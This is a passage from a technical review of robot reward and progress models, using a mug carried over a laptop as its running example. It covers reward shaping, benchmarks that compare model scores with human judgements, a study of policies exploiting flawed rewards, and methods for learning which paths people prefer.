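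Both learned behaviours reach the same subgoal. The agent then used each one as a possible step in planning a route to the final goal. Planning was much faster with the behaviour that went around the field. With the shortest-path behaviour, planning was slower than with single moves alone, perhaps because the path through the field is rarely part of a good plan. Planning still found the best path in every case, because the full task included the penalty for crossing the field.

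In the mug example, the hallway corresponds to a subgoal such as "the mug is above B", and the grey field to the space above the laptop. A reward based on the distance to the next subgoal has the same flaw as the shortest-path subtask, because it replaces the original penalties with a count of steps. But the agent could learn to avoid the grey field only because the designers had put a penalty for it in the reward. If the reward includes no penalty for moving the mug over the laptop, a reward-respecting subtask won't discourage that path either.

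A more realistic measure of distance solves part of the problem. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared straight-line distance with the length of the shortest path through the gap. The agent could see only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares around itself. With both sizes, it learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line potential or no shaping, and the straight-line potential showed no clear advantage over no shaping. The shortest path avoids lava and walls because lava ends the attempt and walls block the way. An open laptop does neither to a robot arm, so the shortest path for the mug goes over it unless someone marks that space as blocked.

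### When some of the preference gets through

The argument so far assumes that the robot's reward is the change in a score, that the score depends only on the current state, and that the labels ignore the route. If any of these assumptions doesn't hold, a preference about the path can affect the reward.

Some methods, such as RoboLongR, use the progress score itself as the reward at every step, so the total reward is the sum of the scores along the route. If the laptop square has its ordinary score of 0.6, the direct route earns 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 and the detour earns 3.0. If a model scores the laptop square at 0.1 instead, the direct route's total drops to 2.3, and later rewards don't make up the difference.

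This works only if the model gives the laptop square a low score, and other effects can easily outweigh that score. The detour's 3.0 beats 2.8 only because it has two more steps to collect reward. A robot that took the direct route and paused once at (3,0) would earn 3.6. The order also depends on when the attempt ends. If every attempt lasts ten steps and the mug stays at B once it arrives, the direct route earns 8.8 and the detour 7.0. Lowering the laptop square's score to 0 would reduce the direct route's total only to 8.2, still more than the detour's.

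A model can score everything that has happened so far instead of the current state alone. The changes in score still telescope, but the last score now depends on the route. If a model gave the finished delivery 1.0 after a detour around the laptop and 0.7 after a pass over it, the undiscounted returns would be 0.8 and 0.5, and the robot would have a reason to go around. A simpler version would add a flag to the state that switches on when the mug passes over the laptop and stays on, much like HIRL's subgoal flags.

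This works only if the model's images include the crossing, and they may not. SARM's recent images cover less than the last ten seconds, so by the end of the task they no longer include a crossing from fifteen seconds earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that a longer record gives a model stronger evidence but makes it harder to use while the robot is working.

The labels also have to lower the final score, which RoboReward's grading rules would not do, and that score has to stay in the total. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the shaping term to histories and argues that the optimal policy still doesn't change. With the end potential set to zero, both routes again earn the same total, no matter how much information the model has about the crossing.

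**Learning from careful demonstrators.** If everyone who demonstrates the task avoids the laptop, their caution might affect the score. Ghasemipour and colleagues give an argument for this. Let V(s) be minus the number of steps that the demonstrators would still need from state s. The reward for moving from s to s′ then splits into two parts:

V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping. The remaining term, (1 − γ)V(s′), is higher in states from which the demonstrators finish quickly. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the reward keeps the robot close to situations that the demonstrators handle well. If the demonstrators struggled whenever the mug was near the laptop, the robot would have some reason to keep the mug away from it.

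Caution alone does not have this effect. Suppose that on the mug's grid all demonstrators go around the laptop. They need six steps from A and five from (1,0), because they have to avoid the laptop square. Suppose also that the model estimates two steps to go for a mug already above the laptop, since the quickest way out is onwards to B. The predicted steps to go on the direct route are then 6, 5, 2, 1 and 0, so the rewards are 1, 3, 1 and 1. Moving the mug over the laptop earns the largest reward, because that step skips the part of the journey where the demonstrators took care. With the discount of 0.9, the direct route returns 5.24. The detour earns 1 at each of its six steps and returns 4.69.

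In an experiment by Ghasemipour and colleagues, training removed a detour in this way. They simulated a point that had to move to a target, and deliberately made the demonstrations inefficient by sending the point through five waypoints first. A policy that copied the demonstrations also went through the waypoints. After further training with a reward based only on the predicted number of steps left, the policy quickly came close to the most efficient path.

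In that test the waypoints served no purpose, so dropping them was an improvement. The method's main attraction is also that it can improve on demonstrators. In one robot set-up, 10 per cent more robot time spent on this kind of practice raised the success rate from 45 to 75 per cent, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60. But the reward does not distinguish a pointless waypoint from a detour around a laptop, so practising for faster progress tends to remove both, whereas copying the demonstrations preserves them.

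## What do tests show about progress models and badly executed tasks?

Tests on videos of real robots show that progress models often give high scores to attempts that people mark down, for instance because the robot knocked into something or spilled what it was pouring. The models agree least with people on tasks that need fine handling. Most of this evidence concerns robots that failed the task or did it to the wrong object, and much less concerns robots that finished the task in a way people didn't want.

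### Model scores and human scores

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human evaluators, using RoboArena videos of 723 real-robot tasks. The models were ReWiND, GVL (with GPT-5 as its vision-language model) and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress using a picture of the finished task. For each task, an evaluator watched two to six attempts without knowing which robot policy made each one, and scored each attempt from 0 for failure to 100 for success.

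Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over an attempt. For every pair of attempts at the same task with different human scores, they checked whether the model's totals ranked the two in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models for four of the seven kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share of pairs ranked as the evaluator ranked them |
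|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 427 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Turning an object to a new position | 68 | low to middle 0.60s |
| Pouring | 30 | low to middle 0.60s |
| Using a tool | 47 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

For ReWiND and GVL, these totals are sums of progress scores, not of changes in the score, so a low score in the middle of an attempt would have lowered the total. The disagreement with people therefore comes from the scores themselves, not from the cancelling described in the previous section.

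In one video, a two-armed robot was instructed to lift the lid off a bowl and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, yet the scores from all three models kept rising. In another video, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND rose. GVL's prompt included an instruction for GPT-5 to consider unsafe behaviour and allowed a score of 0 for a clear safety violation.

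The ranking results do not show how much of the disagreement is about the way the robot carried out the task. An evaluator's single score covers both the outcome and the handling, and a robot that spills half the nuts has done worse on both. Accuracy falls on harder tasks, perhaps partly because their outcomes are difficult to judge.

A camera doesn't record force or touch, so one could object that the models may lack the information they need. Tian and colleagues accept this limitation, but reply that people could judge these attempts without such signals. The objection is weak in the mug example, because a camera with a clear view can show that the mug is above the laptop.

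### Giving a model examples of bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues attribute the high scores to a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data, since researchers usually discard failures or never release them. They tested a remedy on GVL alone. They did not retrain it, but added examples of failure to its prompt in three steps:

- Written descriptions of common failures, drawn from the evaluators' comments on each task, brought no significant improvement.
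- Descriptions with videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simpler tasks, such as picking up and pushing, but did not help with tool use.
- Descriptions, videos and a score for each moment of a bad attempt raised accuracy by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use.

GVL generated the example's moment-by-moment scores itself. It scored the same pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the evaluator had. They then used that set's scores for the worse attempt as the example. In one video, a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when its prompt included such an example.

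These gains probably overstate what a model would achieve on an unfamiliar task, because the examples came from the same tasks as the test. Training may also help. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, from Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute, describes a model fine-tuned on comparisons built from a policy's successes and failures. It detected subtle failures better than earlier progress methods.

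Another proposal is to have a reward model estimate how uncertain it is, which would avoid the work of collecting examples of bad behaviour. Tian and colleagues doubt that this would work with successful examples alone, because researchers can't use those to measure how often the model accepts an attempt it should reject.

### What people rate when they rate progress

Asking people for progress scores would not necessarily capture how the robot did the task. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran three studies with 116 people in total for *How Much Progress Did I Make?*. They define progress as the percentage of the task completed and say it should ideally be the same for a given state however the robot reached it, so their definition excludes the route.

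In one study, people watched a robot perform five versions of a six-part tea-making task. One group of 18 rated progress from 0 to 100, and another group of 18 gave a general rating on the same scale. The table shows the average ratings at the last step.

| What the robot did | Progress rating | General rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
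| Missed the stirrer, then went back for it and finished | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Missed the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Dropped the cup at the beginning and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

Dropping the cup onto the table lowered the average general rating by 32.4 points but the average progress rating by only 2.5, leaving it close to full progress. The middle half of the progress ratings spanned 15 points, compared with 2.75 for the perfect version, so some people did take off progress for the drop. With 18 people in a group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

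The general rating has a different weakness. Its value at the last step may barely reflect a mistake made much earlier, such as crossing the laptop halfway through a delivery. A robot that dropped the cup at the beginning and failed still received 91.0 at the end, apparently because its later movements looked clean.

Progress ratings also showed when the robot's actions were useless but harmless. The ratings stayed roughly level or dipped slightly while the robot stirred without a stirrer, and recovered after it went back for the stirrer. General ratings fell much further during such mistakes, even when the robot later corrected them.

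Some movements that add no progress are sensible precautions. In the third study, Yu and colleagues asked 40 passers-by in a university building to use a robot arm to add a topping to ice cream, and 34 succeeded. Fourteen people shook the jar slightly to check that the gripper held it, and 17 poured out a little first to check the jar's position. Successful participants rated their final progress at 98.8 on average, so these checks barely lowered it. But a method that weights each action by its gain in progress, such as RA-BC, could give the checks little weight and teach the robot to leave them out.

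### Motion without effect and objects in the wrong place

RoboArena contains many kinds of mistake, so its results don't show which kinds a model misses. Liang and colleagues separate these kinds in RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that accompanies their survey. It has 1,117 videos of robots controlled by learned policies attempting 52 tasks. Many videos show the same attempt from different cameras, so there are far fewer separate attempts. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition it had met no longer held. Rules then turned these marks into a reference score that can fall as well as rise.

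The benchmark has four groups of videos, called suites, each of which separates two things that usually occur together:

- **Action and effect.** The robot wipes with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
- **Smooth movement and correct movement.** The robot handles an object well but chooses the wrong object or destination, leaves out an item, or skips a step that had to come first.
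- **Reaching a condition and keeping it.** The robot puts a book on a shelf and later knocks the shelf over.
- **What happened and what the camera shows.** The camera doesn't show whether the robot has met the condition.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general vision-language models. They counted a failed attempt as receiving *false credit* if its final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. On 34 failed attempts from the first two suites, Flora-Rewarder gave false credit least often, in 3 per cent of cases, and VLAC-8B most often, in 72 per cent. Robometer gave it in 9 per cent. The sample is small enough that 3 per cent is a single attempt, but the gap between the best and worst models is large.

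Models were especially poor at detecting misplaced objects. The reference score decreased in 54 cases after a robot put something at the wrong destination. General vision-language models detected between 4 and 35 per cent of these decreases when they compared one frame with the next, and at most 6 per cent when they scored all the frames of a video in order. Some specialised models did better, but none detected more than half.

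A model that often predicts a fall in progress will catch some by chance, so Liang and colleagues compared these figures with how often each model predicted a fall at any moment. After wrong placements, the general models beat that rate by at most 4 percentage points. After drops and failed releases, they beat it by 10 to 36 points. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5, a general vision-language model, rose to full progress.

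Liang and colleagues explain that dropping an object looks like a setback, but putting it in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. Carrying a mug over a laptop would probably look like progress too, because an instruction that mentions only destination B doesn't specify a route for the model to check.

Many of the same models are good at picking out completed attempts. Liang and colleagues ranked the attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. With Robometer's scores, all of the kept attempts were fully complete, and with RoboReward's, 93 per cent were, compared with an expected 47 per cent in a random selection. This method can select completed deliveries, but it has not been shown to select only careful ones.

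RRM-Bench-1K tests objects, destinations, order and lost achievements, but not which region the robot crosses on the way, or its speed, force or tilt.

### Why a high value-order correlation proves little

Liang and colleagues also calculated value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely scores follow time. A control that ignores the video and returns only the share of time elapsed gets a perfect VOC of 1.000. The best of the 27 evaluators, Claude Opus 5.5, gets 0.929.

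The control gives every attempt the same final score, whether good or bad, so its Kendall's tau is 0. It also never predicts a fall, so its F1 score for falls is 0. Learned models can have a similar weakness. RoboReward has a VOC of 0.807 but an F1 score for falls of only 0.072, the lowest of the specialised models. Robometer has a VOC of 0.832 and an F1 score for falls of 0.214.

VOC uses successful attempts, in which time and achievement mostly advance together. In 131 other attempts, the robot lost progress at some point or never finished, so the two diverged. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with achievement in most of these attempts. The median gap between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, so this is a slight tendency and doesn't mean that the scores are independent of the video.

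Accuracy at predicting rises and falls can also mislead, because about nine in ten changes in the reference score are rises. A control that always predicts a rise has an F1 score of 0 for falls, but its average F1 score for rises and falls was still higher than that of half of the 18 specialised models tested with one camera.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, found a similar pattern on a benchmark of 35 tasks for two-armed robots. Its videos include errors the robot doesn't try to correct, errors it corrects, and errors it tries but fails to correct. Models that scored well on forward progress could still respond poorly when the robot lost progress. Some that estimated progress well had difficulty recognising a successful correction.

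A high VOC should not reassure the laptop's owner, because a score that rises steadily on both routes has a high VOC on both, whether or not the model detects that one route crosses the laptop.

### What happens when a robot trains on the score

Training can make a rare mistake common if the mistake earns a high score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a *wrong-object failure* when the arm opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not open the middle one far enough.

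The reward model stayed frozen while the robot learned from it. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate that the task is complete | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score, with its usual rule for ending an attempt | +5.7 | +11.1 |
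| RoboReward's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, training would have appeared to be going well. The result also held on a real arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent for policies trained on true completion and 8.3 per cent before training.

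A standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, this fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. Wrong-object failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected failures that were easier to tell from successes.

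Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the robot's initial behaviour. In the ideal case, the probability of each trajectory changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A larger β keeps the robot closer to its initial behaviour. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-object failures therefore became more common along with successes, despite scoring slightly lower, and attempts that achieved little became rarer.

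The same arithmetic applies to the mug. Suppose an untrained robot delivers it over the laptop in 20 per cent of attempts, delivers it around the laptop in another 20 per cent, and fails in the rest. The reward is 0.9 for either delivery and 0.2 for a failure. With β = 0.5, training raises the success rate from 40 to 73 per cent. Half of the deliveries still cross the laptop, so crossings rise from 20 to 36.5 per cent of attempts.

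Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that can be run before training. It scores a sample of the robot's initial attempts and tests whether the unwanted outcome scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their training studies, and they made seven of them in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube, and a decoy cube stood where Robometer's scores favoured it. The check predicted that training would make stacking the decoy more common, and training raised the share of attempts that did so from 20 to 69 per cent.

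They also found a fix for the wrong-drawer problem. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position, re-rendered the images and scored the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earned no credit, and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points. The fix would not help the laptop's owner, because carrying a mug over a laptop doesn't move the laptop.

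Luo and colleagues also counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, including attempts that opened the middle one too. This count comes closer to measuring an unwanted side effect of a successful task. Such attempts rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 points with true completion. Subtracting the wrong-object failures leaves rises of 4.8 and 3.4 points among successful attempts. These rises are unsurprisingly close, since true completion doesn't penalise disturbing the upper drawer either.

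### Has anyone tested a region to avoid?

A direct test of whether a progress model accounts for a region to avoid would give the model two successful attempts that differ only in whether the robot entered that region. Liang and colleagues list what 13 robot reward model benchmarks measure, including their own benchmark and RoboValue. The list covers success, progress, frame order, hesitation, retries and lost progress. None of the 13 has the robot's route or its avoidance of a region as a stated target.

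The nearest case is the single video of the lid hitting the bowl, which involves contact that the instruction ruled out. People sometimes object to where a robot goes. Tian and colleagues include a robot that "approaches the goal but contacts a forbidden region" among their examples of failure descriptions, but they report no separate accuracy for such cases.

A model that reflected a preference about order could score worse on one of RoboValue's tests. Liu and colleagues include videos in which the robot completes the same task in different valid orders, and they check that each subtask earns a consistent amount of credit whatever the order. This is reasonable when nobody minds the order. But if the owner wants the laptop closed before the mug is moved, a model that gave more credit to that order could do worse on the test.

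Experiments with cups and laptops, including the one by Ngui, McBeth and Amato, isolate regions the robot should avoid, but they test methods that learn preferences rather than progress models.

The table compares the evidence by whether the robot still completed the task, because we can distinguish dislike of how the robot worked from dislike of the result only when the attempt succeeded.

| Source | Unwanted behaviour | Did the robot complete the task? | What the evidence supports |
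|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Unsafe contact, spills, poor handling, shortcuts | Sometimes | Models disagree with people about overall quality, which includes manner |
| Yu and colleagues | A dropped cup, a missed stirrer | In some versions | People's progress ratings largely leave out manner; no model took part |
| Liang and colleagues | No effect, wrong place or order, lost achievements | Not in the failures used to measure false credit | Models make errors about progress and completion |
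| Liu and colleagues | Errors, with successful or failed corrections | Depends on the correction | Models make errors about lost and recovered progress |
| Luo and colleagues | Wrong drawer or cube | Not in the main measure | Training can make high-scoring failures more common |

Researchers could run the missing test without much difficulty. They could record pairs of deliveries with the same start, finish and duration, one passing over the laptop and one going around it, and ask people which they prefer. They could then check whether a progress model gives the preferred delivery a higher return. The durations would need to match because a model could otherwise tell the routes apart by how long they took.

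## Would more subgoals or a fuller instruction solve the problem?

The designer could add subgoals that lead the mug around the laptop, or the owner could put the preference into the instruction, such as "carry the mug to B and keep it away from the laptop". Extra subgoals work as long as the laptop stays in the same place. A fuller instruction still applies when the laptop moves, but it helps only if the reward model has learned how those words relate to a route.

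### Reaching a place and staying out of one

A subgoal is a *reach condition*. A trajectory meets it if at least one of its states does. A region to avoid is an *avoid condition*, which a trajectory meets only if all of its states lie outside the region:

- reach G: s(t) is in G for some t
- avoid L: s(t) is outside L for every t

A reach condition, such as getting the mug above B, stays met once the robot has met it, so a simple flag can record it. A single crossing permanently breaks an avoid condition, and success can be confirmed only when the attempt ends. *Temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences, has separate operators for the two, usually read as "eventually" and "always". A list of subgoals, however long, contains only reach conditions, so it doesn't specify what happens between them.

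Extra subgoals, or *waypoints*, can still steer the robot. On the mug's grid, A is at (0,0), B is at (4,0) and the laptop is at (2,0). Suppose the designer adds one waypoint at (2,1), beside the laptop. Three shortest paths lead from A to the waypoint, and one of them (right, right, up) crosses the laptop. One of the three shortest paths from the waypoint to B also crosses it. Of the nine combinations, five cross the laptop at least once.

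Two waypoints, at (1,1) and (3,1), do better. Every shortest path that visits them in order takes six steps and avoids the laptop. If the score measures the distance left along this route, the first step of the detour also counts as progress instead of a loss. A robot that goes straight to B gets no credit for arriving, because it has skipped the waypoints.

There is still no penalty for crossing the laptop. A robot could visit (1,1), drop back to row 0, pass over the laptop, climb to (3,1) and go on to B. This takes eight steps instead of six, but the total reward is the same without discounting. The waypoints keep the mug from passing over the laptop only because the shortest route through them happens to avoid it, and that may change if somebody moves the laptop.

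| Where the laptop is | Shortest path through the two waypoints | Shortest path the owner would accept |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0), as the designer found it | 6 steps, avoids the laptop | 6 steps, around the laptop |
| (2,1) | 6 steps, crosses the laptop | 4 steps, straight to B |
| Off the desk | 6 steps | 4 steps, straight to B |

In the second row, the waypoints force the shortest path over the laptop although the straight route is clear.

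The designer could define the waypoints relative to the laptop, one row above it and one column to either side. With the laptop at (2,1), the waypoints would move to (1,2) and (3,2). The mug would then avoid the laptop, but it would take eight steps when four would be enough. A motion planner could calculate new waypoints for each layout, but someone would first have to state the avoid condition, which specifies the region to avoid.

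Waypoints are enough when the layout is fixed, as on a factory bench, and the robot's motion can't vary much between neighbouring waypoints. They are less useful for specifying how the robot should move, because it can hold the mug level at each waypoint and tilt it in between.

### What a more detailed instruction did to Robometer's score

Robometer receives the instruction along with the video, so its score could in principle depend on a route that the instruction describes. Under its prompt, the model is also supposed to predict zero progress if the robot isn't performing the specified task.

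Liang and colleagues studied how the wording of an instruction affects predicted progress on a coffee-making task, whose steps include picking up a pod, closing a lid and placing the cup. Predicted progress tended to level off and sometimes fell with a brief instruction, but rose consistently with a more detailed one. They conclude that, given enough detail, predicted progress can keep rising even while the robot moves away from an object it needs for the task.

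More detail would help with the detour, because the detour's first step takes the mug further from B. But the evidence is one plotted example without summary scores, and it shows only that more detail can raise the score of a robot doing the task properly. The laptop's owner also needs the score to fall when the robot does it improperly. A test of this would score two successful deliveries, one over the laptop and one around it, under the same instruction to keep away from the laptop.

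One of Robometer's test sets includes a task roughly like this. A robot at MIT had to pick up a mouse and place it on one object while avoiding another, and the recordings include attempts of different quality. Robometer achieved a Kendall's tau of 0.57 on the whole set, but the set also includes tasks such as moving a banana, folding a towel and stirring beans, so we can't tell from this figure how well the model handles avoidance.

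Robometer's training gives some reason to doubt that a fuller instruction would solve the problem. The model learned to match videos to instructions from pairs of different tasks, and on new recordings it picked the matching video in 98 per cent of such pairs. But it is much easier to tell a video of a towel being folded from one of a banana being moved than to tell apart two videos of the same mug being moved along different routes.

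The crossing also has to appear in the model's input, which is eight frames spread evenly from the start of the attempt to the current moment. At the end of a 14-second delivery, the frames are two seconds apart, so a one-second crossing may appear in none of them. Even if the score drops during the crossing, a robot rewarded for changes in the score can regain the lost reward when the score recovers.

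### Drawing the whole path on the last image

In *MotIF*, Hwang, Hejna and colleagues (2024) track one point, usually on the gripper or the object the robot is handling, and draw its whole path over the last camera image. The line shades from white to green and ends in a red circle. They fine-tuned a version of LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to take this single picture, the task instruction and a description of the motion, and output 1 if the motion fits the description and 0 if it doesn't.

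Their dataset, MotIF-1K, has 653 demonstrations by people and 369 by a robot, across 13 kinds of task, from stirring to brushing hair. Each task appears with two to five different motions, some of which start and end in the same place. In one of their examples, which is close to the mug task, the shortest path past a laptop is preferable when a cup is empty, but a cup of water needs a detour.

In one recording, the robot puts a cup down to the lower left of a laptop without passing over it. The model accepted the description "move farther from the laptop, move downward, then move to the left" and rejected "move over the laptop". Neither description had appeared in its training data. The laptop's owner cares about this distinction, but this is only one recording.

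The main test used 134 robot demonstrations, including some with unfamiliar motions, objects or camera angles. Hwang and colleagues paired each demonstration with its correct description and ten wrong ones. In the table, precision is the share of accepted descriptions that were correct, and recall is the share of correct descriptions the model accepted.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
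| GPT-4o, without fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on the last image alone | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned on four frames in one picture | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned on the last image with the path drawn on it | 0.95 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results don't show what current models can do. Most of the improvement over them came from fine-tuning. Drawing the path raised recall from 0.79 to 0.89, or about 13 more demonstrations out of 134, but lowered precision slightly.

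A model that was not given the path did surprisingly well on a test about paths, probably because the wrong descriptions were easy to rule out. For each demonstration, Hwang and colleagues used the ten descriptions least similar to the correct one, and many of these may not have suited the task at all. A model can reject "make 5 strokes downward" for a picture of a cup without knowing which way the cup moved. A harder test would use wrong descriptions that differ from the correct one only in the route.

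The model also needed robot demonstrations in its training data. Its recall was 0.33 with human demonstrations alone, and adding 100 robot demonstrations raised it to 0.89.

A line on a flat image doesn't show depth, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. If the camera faces the desk from the front, the line for a mug that passes behind the laptop can cross the laptop's screen in the image. The line also doesn't show how far the mug tilted or how hard the gripper held it.

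Hwang and colleagues used the model to rank motions and to decide whether a robot should stop or try again. They suggested using it as a reward for reinforcement learning but had not yet done so. The model's output covers the whole path, which would be useful in a reward because a robot couldn't cancel out a crossing by moving away from the laptop afterwards.

The 83 trajectories in Robometer's training data that include stirring three times come from MotIF-1K. Liang and colleagues chose them to help the model keep track of repeated movements, not because of where the robot goes.

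### Separate rewards for choosing a subtask and carrying it out

A language model can also turn a stated preference into a penalty before training begins. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, do this with two rewards:

- r_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask) applies when the robot chooses what to do next
- r_L(state, current subtask, action) applies at each step while it carries out a subtask

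The first level of a two-level reward can express a preference about order, and the second a preference about the path or the manner of moving. An ordinary, or *flat*, reward depends only on the state and the action. The two-level form can provably express everything a flat reward can, as well as some preferences that a flat reward can't.

Their example is a simulated kitchen in which a robot has to move apples and eggs from a table to a sink, with a stool nearby. The user wants the robot to alternate between apples and eggs, and to stay at least 1.5 metres from the stool on its way to pick up or put down an egg. The user doesn't mind how close it gets when the object is an apple.

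A flat reward can make the penalty for being near the stool depend on whether the robot is holding an egg. But when the robot heads for the table with nothing in its gripper, the state doesn't show whether it is going for an egg or an apple. The low-level reward has the current subtask as an input, so it can apply the penalty on one trip and not on the other. Adding the current subtask to the state would also solve this, much as HIRL's flags solve the problem of the passage between two goals.

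Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write the rewards as computer code. They gave it a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code, a list of the subtasks and actions, and the preferences in plain words. A filter discarded code that didn't run or that relied on unavailable variables. The robot trained on the preference rewards plus a reward for completing the task or subtask. The stool penalty applies at every step the robot spends inside the 1.5 metres, and moving away doesn't restore the lost reward.

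Qian and colleagues used a reference score to measure how well the trained robots followed the stool rule. The score subtracts 1 point for each step inside the forbidden distance on an egg subtask. Among robots trained on rewards written by GPT-4o, the table includes only those that still completed the task.

| Reward used in training | Average score on the stool rule | Share with a perfect score |
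|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −23.4 | 0% |
| Flat, written by GPT-4o | −35.2 | 0% |
| Two-level, written by GPT-4o | −3.8 | 75% |
| Flat, written by an expert | 0 | 100% |
| Two-level, written by an expert | 0 | 100% |

GPT-4o's flat rewards failed because they penalized the robot only at the step when it picked up or put down an object, not on the way there. The expert's flat reward kept the robot away from the stool, but it did so even on apple trips, when the rule didn't apply. A flat reward is therefore enough if a region is always off limits, but the two-level form is needed when the rule depends on a subtask that the state doesn't reveal.

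A second simulation supports this. The robot had to avoid danger zones while delivering supplies, but not on the way to fetch them. Here the state shows whether the robot is carrying something, and the gap between flat and two-level rewards was much smaller. With flat rewards written by GPT-4o, 62.5 per cent of the robots had a perfect score on this rule, compared with 76.9 per cent with two-level rewards.

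Following the preferences in the kitchen lowered the task reward. The average task reward, calculated by subtracting the preference scores from the reported totals, was 31.6 for robots trained on the task alone and 27.6 for those trained on the expert's two-level reward. Each step slightly reduces the task reward, so the difference probably reflects the extra steps needed to avoid the stool and to alternate between apples and eggs.

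All these results come from simulation. Qian and colleagues also asked 30 people to rate videos of the trained robots on a scale from 1 to 5, but the videos didn't include the kitchen with the stool. Raters scored robots trained with two-level rewards much higher than those trained with flat rewards for following preferences about order. In the supply task, for example, the averages were 4.76 and 2.42. The two groups of robots got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones.

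The simulator also gave the reward code the exact positions of the robot and the stool. A real robot would have to work these out from its cameras before it could apply the 1.5-metre rule.

*Reward machines*, which define a reward through temporal logic, are another way to write down such rules. Qian and colleagues note that researchers have mainly used them to speed up learning, and that it is not yet known how easily people could specify them.

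### What each remedy needs

Each remedy needs something different from the person, the sensors and the training.

| Remedy | What a person must state | What the system must observe | What training must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Points that lead around the laptop in each layout | Whether the mug has reached each point | Practice with the added subgoals |
| Fuller instruction to a progress model | The region to avoid, in words | The crossing, in the frames it receives | Successful deliveries that break the instruction and get a lower score |
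| Drawing of the path | The wanted route, in words | The path, from an angle that separates it from the laptop | Right and wrong descriptions of similar routes |
| Separate reward for each subtask | The region, the distance and the subtasks concerned | The positions of the mug and the laptop | Practice with the penalty |

In all four cases, somebody has to know the preference beforehand and be able to express it. "Stay 1.5 metres from the stool" is easy to turn into code, but "don't go too close" and "hold it gently" require the designer or the language model to choose a distance or a force. The owner may also not mention the laptop, because few people would think to warn a robot about it until they see a full mug pass over the keyboard. The robot would then have to learn the preference from the owner's choices or corrections.

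## How can preferences about the path be learned and combined with progress?

People can teach a robot which path they prefer by comparing recorded attempts or by moving its arm along that path. Either method gives the robot a second reward, or a limit on where it may go, in addition to its reward for progress. On the mug's grid, a small penalty for entering the laptop's square makes the detour the better route, as long as leaving the square doesn't cancel the penalty. Finding a penalty that also works on other desks is harder.

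### Learning to avoid a region from 25 comparisons

The maze experiment in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* shows how little feedback a simple path preference can need. A simulated ball had to reach a goal without entering a marked area in the middle of the maze. The method works entirely from old recordings, here of the ball travelling between random points:

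1. Train several neural networks on a few initial comparisons of short clips, using the Bradley-Terry model. The networks start from different random values, so they tend to disagree wherever the comparisons provide little information.
2. Search the recordings for the pair of clips on which the networks disagree most. If a share p of them favours the first clip, the disagreement is p(1 − p). A split of four to three gives 0.24, and a unanimous vote gives 0.
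3. Ask for a comparison of that pair, add the answer to the data and train again.
4. Use the learned reward to score every recorded step, and train a policy on the scored recordings without any new practice. This last part is called *offline reinforcement learning*.

After 25 questions chosen this way, the ball took a longer route around the marked area. The evidence is a plot of its paths, with no count of how often the ball entered the area.

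In a small study with the same method, six people taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although none of the recordings contained a full circle. Circling has no end state, so their preference could only be about the path.

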